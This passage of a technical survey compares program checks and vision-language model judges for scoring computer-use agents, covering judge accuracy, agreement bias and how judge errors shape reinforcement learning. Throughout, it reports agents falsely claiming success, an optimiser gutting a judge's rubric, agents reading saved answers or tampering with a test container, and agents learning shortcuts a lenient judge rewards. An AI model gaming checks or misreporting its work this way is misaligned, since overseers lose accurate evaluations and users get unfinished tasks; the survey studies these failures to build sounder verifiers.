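1. Compare the cart before and after the attempt, and fail the attempt unless the cart has exactly one new item.
2. Look up the item in the catalogue, and fail the attempt unless it is an opaque phone case.
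3. Find the lowest price among the opaque cases, here $9, and pass the attempt only if the item has that price.

The last step compares prices, so either $9 case passes. A check for one specific product number, like VisualWebArena's check for the red blanket, would reject one of them.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates checks, gives the environment's state priority over the agent's account of what it did. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it, but the database shows whether it did. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent without this rule wrote a check for a customer-service task. The check accepted an attempt because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity verification.

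### Producing checks in large numbers

Writing checks by hand takes a lot of work. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark that took roughly 3,000 person-hours to build 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. Coding agents can now do much of this work.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to write checks for 33 desktop applications. The agent first finds where a program can reliably read an application's state, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or a saved file. It then writes small programs that query this state, about 18 per application, and tests them on the running application with cases that should pass and cases that should fail. It repairs any that return wrong results and tests them again.

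These tests cover only the problems the coding agent anticipated, so a further stage uses real attempts. A strong computer-use agent carries out fairly easy tasks, and a language model judges whether each attempt met each criterion. The system compares these verdicts with the program's. If the program seems at fault, the system can change the check but not the task or the recording. The verdicts differed on 159 of 450 attempts, and Wei and colleagues attributed 76 of these to the check. The system repaired 68 of the 76, including 47 on the first try.

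On 120 tasks that people also scored, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with human verdicts from about 85% to 94%. An LLM judge given the same checklist and the screenshots agreed with people 79% of the time. Screenshots can hide small mistakes. One agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but put both words in one cell, which looks almost the same on screen but is quite different in the file. The comparison favours programs, however, because Wei and colleagues had left out tasks that code could not fully check. The judge was still useful for finding bugs in the checks.

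*CUA-Gym*, by Wang and colleagues, divides the work between two coding agents. The Generator writes one script that sets up the starting state and another that produces a finished example. The Discriminator writes the check from the task description. It can inspect both states but not the Generator's scripts, because a check based on those scripts might test whether an agent followed the same procedure instead of whether it completed the task. The system accepts the result only if both scripts run, the check gives 1 to the finished example and 0 to the starting state, and the check's code contains no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists.

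These conditions test the check on only two states. A check that accepts any phone case will satisfy them if the starting cart is empty and the finished cart holds the right case. Wang and colleagues therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the tasks, and compared the program's scores with those of a VLM judge. If the two disagreed too much, the check went back for revision. This comparison exposes the faulty phone-case check only if Claude chooses a wrong case. This stage and a vote by several language models together removed about 4,400 tasks and left 32,112.

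Training on about a third of these tasks improved the agents. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, success rose from 54.5% to 62.1% for a model with 35 billion parameters and from 62.2% to 72.6% for one with 397 billion. On WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data, the gains were 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points. Generated checks are therefore good enough to train on. Wang and colleagues did not also train an agent on a VLM judge's verdicts, so the results don't establish whether a judge would have done worse. SeekJudge's developers have, however, compared a judge with rule-based rewards.

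The number of generated tasks can overstate how many are useful. *SCALECUA* (2026) produced more than 24,000 checkable tasks but counted fewer than 3,000 as high-quality for reinforcement learning.

Rana and Ivanov think the trouble starts when developers create the instruction, environment, example solution and check separately. The four can then describe slightly different tasks, a problem Rana and Ivanov call artifact drift. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the check accepted empty responses, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

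Anchor produces all four from one mathematical description. Experts explain the rules of a business workflow, and an engineer writes them as constraints and a quantity to optimise, usually cost. A solver then finds the best possible value. If X is the set of plans that satisfy the constraints and c(x) is the cost of plan x, the agent's plan is optimal when

x ∈ X and c(x) = min c(x′) over all x′ in X.

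The phone-case check has the same form, with the opaque cases as X and their prices as c. Any optimal plan can pass, whichever suppliers it uses. Rana and Ivanov used this method to create 300 tasks in Odoo, a program for running a business. On every task, doing nothing scored zero and the solver's solution received full marks. In 16,159 attempts, no agent met all the constraints and achieved a better value than the solver, a result that would have revealed an error. But if the experts forgot a business rule, it would be missing from both the solution and the check, so these tests would not reveal it.

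### Giving programs the final say

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that programs should be able to overrule a language model's approval. The evidence comes from systems that review contracts and code and improve by rewriting their own prompts. These systems do not train a policy network, but the process is similar to training one because the system tries a change, scores the result and keeps the change if the score improves.

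In one run, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken prompt as the best one. In another case, agents found saved answers on the computer and passed all 47 tests. Without access to the files, they passed 68%. An optimiser also learned to fill explanations with terms the judge favoured, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent better at finding defects.

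Wahi's remedy is to apply a change only if

M = 1 and T = 1,

where M is the result of the mechanical checks and T is the language model's verdict. The system then reverses the change if the pass rate on the training cases falls. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Over about fifty rounds of changes, these safeguards stepped in 13 times. In six of those cases, a change had passed the mechanical checks and won the language model's approval but then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

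The failures are good evidence against relying on a judge alone, but weaker evidence that programs are reliable, because ordinary code caused several of them. For example, code filled in the missing ratings, and a bug in another program reversed some of the correct answers, which led the optimiser to delete valid tax rules. For some of the contract work, even the final test relies on a language model to decide whether each test case passes.

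### Valid solutions, changing software and open-ended requests

Whoever writes a check has to anticipate the valid ways of completing a task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two VLMs labelled all the recordings, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every one on which the VLMs disagreed.

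| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Valid solutions rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. WebArena's checks rejected acceptable answers because the text did not match, and OSWorld's checks missed alternative solutions. The audit found no errors in WorkArena's checks, which read records in business software with highly structured state. The samples are small, and the raters often disagreed. On the 104 recordings that everyone labelled, individual raters considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. The audit also left out recorded successes, so it can't measure how often the checks accept failures.

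Generated checks can be even stricter. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the checks that Zhang and colleagues generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official checks more often accepted wrong solutions. If a strict check rejects a valid but unexpected method, its consistency does harm, because the check rejects the method every time and GRPO will usually discourage its use.

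A program can also be vulnerable to tampering. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. It worked because the official checks ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and relied on the output. To prevent this, developers have to keep the check and its evidence out of the agent's reach.

Checks can also break when an application changes. In one of the OpenComputer tasks, an agent correctly tagged and rated three photos in darktable, a photo-editing program. The check looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer stores them, and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. Comparing the check's result with an LLM judge's verdict revealed the mistake.

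Tasks on live websites can become impossible. The broken AssistantBench tasks in the audit involved problems such as CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. A VLM judge can't fix such a task, but it can flag the attempt for exclusion, as Weblica's judge does. CUA-Gym's imitation websites avoid the problem but leave out the log-ins, network delays and rare server faults that agents will encounter on real sites.

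Other requests are hard to check even when the software is stable. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may not be able to detect whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks with criteria that code could not fully check. That number probably understates the problem, because they had already favoured tasks whose results a program could inspect. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their method does not suit negotiation, persuasive writing or decisions that rely on a manager's unstated judgement. Checks of the final state can also miss harm along the way. Wang and colleagues note that their checks can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

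### Combining programs with a judge

Developers can use programs for what code can check and a VLM for the rest. OpenWebRL uses a simple version of this approach, with rules for the clearest failures and GPT-4.1 for the other attempts. In a live shop, a program with access to the cart could confirm that it contains one new item. A VLM could then judge from the recording whether the phone case is opaque and whether the agent passed over a cheaper one.

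Requiring both a vision-language model judge and a program to accept an attempt can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The judge and the program each accept 90% of successes, but the judge accepts 30% of failures and the program accepts 10%. The judge alone would accept 18 successes and 24 failures, a precision of 43%. If their errors are independent, the two together would accept about 16 successes and 2 or 3 failures, a precision of 87%. The gain is smaller if both tend to accept the same failures.

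The drawback is that the combination rejects any success that either the program or the judge rejects. Wahi's rule makes a program's rejection final, which works well for requirements that every valid solution must meet, such as having a phone case in the cart. It works badly if the program accepts only one guessed answer, because the judge can't overturn the rejection of a valid alternative. Zhang and colleagues instruct their system to leave a requirement unchecked if the available evidence can't settle it, instead of inventing a test. A VLM could judge those requirements. Wei and colleagues marked the visual criteria in their 17 excluded tasks for a model to judge, but left hybrid scoring to future work.

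## How often the ratings are wrong, and in which direction

The case for training on a general VLM's verdicts depends on those verdicts being right often enough. This is the first point on which its supporters disagree with people who prefer a fitted reward model or a program. Since 2025, several research groups have compared VLM judges' verdicts with human labels on hundreds of recorded attempts. The best judges have become much more accurate in that time, but most judges still accept failed attempts more often than they reject successful ones.

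### Measuring a judge

Suppose people watch recordings of 100 attempts to buy the cheapest opaque phone case and find that 40 succeeded. A VLM judge then rates the same recordings.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Failures | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, is 36 of 54, or 67%. Recall, the share of successes that the judge accepted, is 36 of 40, or 90%. The true-negative rate, the share of failures that it rejected, is 42 of 60, or 70%, and the false-positive rate is the other 30%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 78%.

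Filtered imitation depends mainly on precision. In this example, a third of the attempts the agent copied would be failures. GRPO also learns from rejected attempts, so the negative predictive value, which is the share of rejections that are right, matters too. Here it is 42 out of 46.

Accuracy can hide a useless judge. If s is the agent's success rate,

accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × true-negative rate.

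When an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts, a judge that accepts every attempt has an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. Only its true-negative rate of zero shows that it never rejects a failure. An agent trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such a judge, because every attempt would receive the same reward.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

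κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share that would match if the judge and the people each accepted the same number of attempts as before but chose them at random. With the table's totals, both would accept 0.54 × 0.40 ≈ 0.22 of the attempts and both would reject 0.46 × 0.60 ≈ 0.28, so pₑ ≈ 0.49 and κ ≈ 0.57. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and a judge that accepts everything gets κ = 0.

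Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With an agent that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the same judge's precision would be only 25%. Precision figures from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the agents succeeded about equally often.

### Web agents in 2025

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models and working on five web benchmarks. Six researchers with experience of web agents labelled each trajectory for success, for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and for pointless repetition.

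None of the 12 judges tested reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, at 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own program checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named it.

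The two kinds of error push an agent's measured success rate in opposite directions, as the results on WebArena show.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent here, but it overrated Llama by only 5 points and Qwen by 19, so a developer can't correct a judge's success rates by subtracting a fixed amount. The uneven errors led the judge to rank Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. The program checks also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o.

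Lù and colleagues traced many of the false positives to the agent's own account of its work. One agent was told to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. In other cases the judge overlooked part of the instruction. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box found it but left it in the cart without checking out, and the judge described this as a purchase.

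Judges were far worse at finding side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for a harmful extra action, the flag was correct about 7% of the time. Penalising an agent based on these flags would mostly punish harmless behaviour.

The judges of early 2025 reached at most 70% precision. Later that year, Andrade and colleagues reported a judge with higher precision on the same trajectories.

### Desktop and phone agents, with newer judges

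*CUARewardBench* tests judges on 272 attempts at desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. People labelled 139 of the attempts successful. The best of seven open-weight models, GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 77.0%. This looks much better than the result on web tasks, but part of the difference may come from the higher share of successful attempts. That share was just over half here, and below 40% in most of the combinations of agent and benchmark for which Lù and colleagues give figures.

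Loosening the prompt traded precision for recall without making the judge much better overall. The figures above come from a strict prompt that also asks about redundant steps and the first error. A looser prompt, which asks only whether the task is done, lowered GLM-4.5V's precision to 76.8% and raised its recall to 92.8%.

The benchmark's developers also tried letting the judge abstain. They combined three judgements, from two models and two prompts, and used a verdict only when all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejections were right. The reported rates imply that the system decided about 178 of the 272 attempts and abstained on the other third. Abstaining could suit training, where an agent can always make more attempts, but the developers did not train an agent this way. If the judges tend to disagree on the hard tasks, the agent would get little practice at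 them.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest and most recent test. It covers 1,019 attempts on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, some of them a hundred steps long. Three annotators labelled each attempt separately, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers gave 27 VLMs the last five screenshots of each attempt and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. They also report results for a hard subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about.

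| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | True-negative rate | Recall, hard subset | True-negative rate, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
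| Qwen3-VL 30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

By these figures, about 86% of the attempts Claude Opus 4.8 accepted on the full set were real successes. That is well above GPT-4o's 70% on web tasks a year earlier, though the two models rated different attempts. The newest models on the list are from spring 2026, so current ones may do better.

On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy was 69.7%, the same as a judge would get by rejecting every attempt, since 70% of them had failed. The model was better than this comparison suggests, because it accepted 70% of the successful attempts rather than none. But about half of the attempts it accepted had failed, so they would make poor training data. The subset was designed to be hard and consists mostly of cases on which trained people had disagreed.

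Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one for the strongest. Accepting an unfinished task made up two-thirds of all errors. Some judges, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, rejected successes more often than they accepted failures.

Sun and colleagues then changed the judges' input to see what the verdicts depended on. Showing three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text record of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts, while removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points. The text contains real evidence, such as what the agent typed, but also any false claim of success. The judges' reliance on it fits the errors that Lù and colleagues found. It also helps to explain why judges did worst on failures where the agent misread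 the screen, since a mistake the agent doesn't notice won't appear in the text.

The verdicts were also inconsistent, which matters for GRPO. When the same judge rated the same attempt again, with some randomness in its answers, 6–9% of verdicts flipped.

Adding more judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. The kappa between pairs of top judges was about 0.71, and a majority vote among three beat the best single judge by only about one point. On 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

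The most accurate judges are also expensive to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a short run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5. They therefore trained OS-Shepherd, a distilled 9-billion-parameter judge, on about 97,000 examples for which several strong judges had agreed, and then on failures that looked like successes. The same run would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd. Before training, the model rejected 59.9% of failures on the full set and 14.1% on the hard subset. Afterwards it rejected 86.0% and 57.6%, but its recall on the full set fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. A version four times as large did only slightly better on the hard subset and no better on the full set. Training can therefore make a small judge much less lenient, although the labels still came from other VLMs.

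Judges were much less reliable at rating how well an agent had succeeded than at deciding whether it had succeeded. Sun and colleagues asked them to rate the agent's efficiency on three levels and how well its actions matched the request on two. GPT-5.5 averaged 68% correct across the efficiency levels and 59% across the two levels for matching the request, where guessing would give 50%. These results are a reason to be cautious about detailed scores such as SIMA 2's 0 to 100, which also reward directness.

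### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues coined the term "agreement bias" for the tendency to accept flawed behaviour. They studied about 1,300 tasks: 910 web tasks in VisualWebArena, 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, and a simulated robot task in which an arm must fit a hook into a base and hang a wrench on it. The web agent succeeded in 47% of its tasks and the desktop agent in 22%. The judge received every screenshot and action and returned "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as acceptance.

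Bias is the average of the judge's reward minus the correct one. In the phone-case example, the judge accepts 54 attempts when 40 succeeded, so its bias is +14 points. All 12 models tested on web and desktop attempts had a positive bias. The paper describes failure detection as low as 50%, but in its detailed results GPT-4.1 mini rejected 40% of failures and the smallest Gemini 2.5 model 34%, while both accepted 96% of successes. GPT-5 rejected 78% of failures.

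The usual ways of improving a model's answers did not remove the problem. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of failures when it reasoned before answering. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised this to 48%, a detailed rubric written for web tasks raised it to 53%, and a longer "thinking" mode raised it to 55%. Offering only "success" and "failure" lowered it to 36%, apparently because the judge had no middle option for doubtful attempts. Majority voting helped little because a single answer was right 48% of the time on failed web attempts, and a vote selects the more common answer even if it is wrong.

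The researchers also tried 28 wordings of the question and scale, including some with reordered criteria or renamed labels. On average, the judge accepted 70% of the attempts in a set where 57% had succeeded.

The bias remained when Andrade and colleagues left the agent's own commentary out of the judge's input, so the agent's confidence can't be the whole explanation. It also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different companies, so it isn't a preference for a model's own work. They suspect the problem originates in training. A model can describe good behaviour when asked, but it doesn't apply that knowledge when judging a particular attempt, and human feedback may have taught it to prefer agreeable answers. The experiments are consistent with this account but do not test it directly.

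The reference labels came from program checks, which also make mistakes. Andrade and colleagues first corrected the clear errors in VisualWebArena's checks. An audit by Dong and colleagues showed that OSWorld's checks also reject some valid solutions. Such errors could explain some of the apparent false positives, but they are too rare to explain why a judge accepts half of all failures.

### Describing success before judging it

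Their remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two steps. In the first, the VLM receives the instruction q and the opening screenshot s₀, but not the attempt, and describes what a good attempt would involve. In the second, it receives the whole trajectory τ together with its own description k:

k = VLM(q, s₀), R = parse(VLM(q, τ, k)).

For the phone case task, the description might include checking which cases are opaque and sorting them by price. When the VLM then reads that the agent added the first search result to the cart, it can compare that action with a standard it wrote before the attempt could influence it.

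The method raised the true-negative rate of every model, by up to 25 points, and accuracy by up to 14 points.

| Judge | Failures rejected, one step | Failures rejected, two steps | Successes accepted, one step | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

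The stricter judges had somewhat lower recall, partly because the program checks count lucky purchases as successes. In one such case, the agent bought a canvas print with grapes without comparing prices.

The gains carried over to agents that received the judge's feedback while they worked. On VisualWebArena, feedback from the ordinary judge raised success from 45% to 46%, and feedback from the two-step judge raised it to 54%. On the robot task, the ordinary judge lowered success from 24% to 16%, while the two-step judge raised it to 32%. The agents tried again in response to the feedback, but their policies did not change, so these results are weak evidence about training.

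The hints that Lù and Reddy gave their judge work in a similar way, because the model that invented each task wrote them before the attempt. With 600 demonstrations, an agent trained on data made with hints reached 37.8% on WebArena, compared with 35.4% without them. The difference is small, but it also suggests that a judge benefits from criteria set before the attempt.

### The Universal Verifier

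*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) took this idea much further. Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase built its Universal Verifier, a program of about 3,000 lines that calls a VLM many times for each attempt. They used GPT-5.2 as the VLM without training it for this task, so the system still counts as a prompted judge.

It begins by writing a rubric from the instruction alone. An early version wrote and scored the rubric in one call, and the model produced criteria that suited whatever the agent had done. Other early rubrics added requirements that weren't in the instruction. One required ticket details and links when the user had only asked for a concert and songs by the artists. The final version forbids such additions and scores each criterion separately, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for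 one early mistake. Some criteria are conditional. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are no organic ones, only the criterion that applies counts toward the score.

Next, the system scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant for each. For the phone case, the price criterion would get the search results, the opacity criterion the product photographs, and the last criterion the cart. This avoids showing the VLM fifty images at once or keeping only the last few.

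The system then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the chosen screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have invented a claim, and the screenshots take precedence. In one attempt, the agent reported that a model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

The result has two parts. The process score is

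r = Σ points earned / Σ points available,

summed over the criteria that apply, and it measures how well the agent worked. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Suppose the agent finds the right phone case but the shop demands a login that the user never supplied. The agent can earn a process score of 1, because the obstacle was outside its control, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no phone case in the cart.

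A further pass checks for side effects, which a rubric written in advance can't list. One agent was asked to compare shipping options for a car part, but it also put the part in the cart. A side effect like this usually turns the outcome into a failure and lowers the process score according to how serious the action was.

Rosset and colleagues compared their system with two older judges. WebVoyager's evaluator gives GPT-4o the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge uses o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to list the task's key points, pick up to five relevant screenshots, and judge from those and the agent's actions. The test set, CUAVerifierBench, contains 140 attempts labelled by Microsoft's own experts and 106 others labelled by annotators working for Browserbase. These are the results for outcomes.

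| Judge | False-positive rate, Microsoft set | Successes rejected, Microsoft set | κ, Microsoft set | False-positive rate, Browserbase set | Successes rejected, Browserbase set | κ, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

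The older judges used older models, so the researchers also ran both with GPT-5.2. On the Microsoft set, their false-positive rates fell to 10% and 7%, so the model accounts for much of the difference there. But the judges then rejected 44% and 57% of successes. The kappa of WebVoyager's evaluator rose only to 0.43, and WebJudge's fell to 0.33. On the Browserbase set, their false-positive rates were still 28% and 26%. The newer judge's design therefore also accounts for some of the difference.

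The 1% figure is probably optimistic. The lead author refined the system over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with human labels, and the Microsoft set was used for this kind of development. The Browserbase set is a better guide to new tasks. The agent succeeded in only about a sixth of its attempts on that set, so even a false-positive rate of 8% noticeably lowers precision, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes. The reported scores imply a precision of roughly 60 to 65%, compared with about 30% for WebJudge and 20% for WebVoyager's evaluator in their original forms. An agent trained to imitate the accepted attempts would still be imitating roughly one failure for every two successes.

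Reaching this accuracy took 65 VLM calls for one typical attempt with 47 screenshots, though many of the calls can run at the same time. It also took about 2,000 lines of prompts, checked against human labels over three weeks. That work reduces a prompted judge's main advantage, which is that a developer can start at once.

### How far people agree with one another

On the Browserbase set, the Universal Verifier matched the annotators' combined label 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Two annotators working separately agreed on 79% of the 106 outcomes, with a kappa of 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their system agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

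However, the annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the system's verdict, and at this stage its kappa with them was only 0.39. It rejected 62% of the attempts they called successes. After they read its reasons, the kappa rose to 0.63. They changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. The fairest figure to compare with the kappa of 0.57 between annotators is the initial 0.39, which is clearly lower.

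The changed labels could mean that the system persuaded people or that it corrected their mistakes. An annotator's comments suggest that many were corrections. In one task, the agent had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another, it chose a used Porsche although a cheaper one that met the requirements was visible in the results. People miss details in long recordings, so a label from someone who watched once isn't always correct.

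People also disagree about which attempts succeeded on other benchmarks. When a second expert labelled some of the WebArena attempts in *AgentRewardBench*, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 other attempts that the benchmark counts as successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one of these, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Some of the disagreement comes from people applying different standards, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

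People agreed less about how well an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. Their kappa for process was between 0.36 and 0.45, depending on the measure, and the Universal Verifier's was 0.43.

The choice of judge can greatly change a published success rate. Rosset and colleagues rescored attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, on the WebVoyager benchmark. The agent's success rate was 74.6% under the benchmark's own evaluator and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier wrongly rejects about three in ten successes, so the true rate is probably between the two.

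### What screenshots cannot show

Even a judge that reads images perfectly can assess only what the recording contains. One task in *CUARewardBench* was to compress a picture to under 600 kilobytes in GIMP, an image editor. The agent succeeded, but the file size never appeared on the screen, so the judge could not confirm it. Screenshots also leave out a web page's structure and hidden attributes. A text outline of the page provides some of this information, but in tests by Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was less precise with the outline and the screenshot together than with the screenshot alone.

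*CUARewardBench* examined 53 errors, and only 1 came from missing evidence of this kind. Reasoning mistakes caused 19 and misread images 16. In one misread image, the agent had left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough, and the judge missed them. Another eight errors came from gaps in the judge's knowledge. For example, it accepted a trajectory in which the agent had magnified the whole display instead of enlarging only the text, which has a separate setting in Ubuntu.

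Missing evidence may cause more than one error in 53, because the annotators in *OSReward* worked from the same recordings as the judges. A failure that left no trace on the screen or in the text could look like a success to both. Lù and colleagues let their experts inspect the website itself when the screenshots were not enough. In the GIMP task, a program that can access the picture could read its size directly, and *CUARewardBench* suggests using such checks alongside a VLM judge.

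## What happens when an agent trains against a judge that errs

A training run can use tens of thousands of verdicts from a VLM judge. Random errors in those verdicts tend to cancel out, but systematic errors do not, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that the judge consistently mistakes for success.

### Errors that average out

Suppose a web agent has a method for buying the cheapest opaque phone case, such as sorting by price and opening each product in turn, and this method succeeds with probability p. The judge accepts a success with probability t and a failure with probability f, whatever the agent did. The method's expected verdict is

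tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

As long as t is greater than f, a method that succeeds more often also gets a higher average reward. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, methods that succeed 30% and 50% of the time get average rewards of 0.34 and 0.50, so a gap of 0.20 in success rate becomes a gap of 0.16 in reward. The constant term f has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

Random errors weaken the training signal, so training needs more attempts. The number of attempts needed to tell two methods apart is roughly proportional to v(1 − v)/(t − f)², where v is the share of all attempts that the judge accepts, t is the share of successes it accepts, and f is the share of failures it accepts. For methods that succeed about 40% of the time, this judge, which accepts 10% of failures, requires about 1.6 times as many attempts as a perfect judge. If it accepted 40% of failures,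 it would require about four times as many as a perfect judge.

On hard tasks, random false positives increase the number of attempts needed more than random false negatives do. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts. A strict judge accepts half of the successes and no failures, while a lenient judge accepts every success and half of the failures. Both have t − f = 0.5, but the strict judge accepts only 2.5% of attempts, all of them successes, and the lenient judge accepts 52.5%, most of them failures. By the formula, the lenient judge requires about ten times as many attempts as the strict one. If the agent instead succeeds 95% of the time, the strict judge requires about ten times as many as the lenient one.

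### Errors that depend on what the agent does

The calculation assumes that t and f are the same for every method. Suppose the agent can also put the first search result in the cart and write a message explaining why it is the cheapest opaque case. This shortcut never finds the right case, but the judge accepts it half the time. Its average reward is 0.50, while the careful method, which succeeds 30% of the time, averages 0.34. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut, and more attempts only make the difference in reward clearer. The careful method would have to succeed more than half the time to earn more than the shortcut, so the shortcut's advantage is largest on tasks that the agent can't yet do well.

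A test of the judge before training could easily miss an error that the agent later learns to exploit. Suppose the agent starts by using a careful method in 980 of 1,000 attempts and a shortcut that never completes the task in the other 20. The careful method fails 686 times, and the judge accepts about 69 of those failures, along with 10 of the 20 shortcuts. Its measured false-positive rate is 79 out of 706, or 11%. If training then moves the agent entirely to the shortcut, the false-positive rate rises to 50%. The average reward rises from 0.34 to 0.50 even though the success rate falls from 29% to zero.

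VLM judges make errors that depend on the agent's behaviour. Their agreement bias leads them to accept flawed attempts. In the web tests by Lù and colleagues, many false positives came from attempts in which the agent wrote that it had succeeded.

### The nut that never reached its peg

In one experiment, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained an agent only on rewards from a prompted judge. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the agent never completed the task in any of five runs. The judge often reported success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. OpenWebRL's agent had a milder version of this problem when it trained on the verdicts of a small judge that had not learned from GPT-4.1.

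The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before the agent starts to train. A person provides 3 to 10 demonstrations and marks where the task is complete. The method turns each demonstration into many clips that all begin at the start and end at different steps, so most of them show an unfinished task. A second VLM looks at examples that the judge got wrong and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it raises

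true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate.

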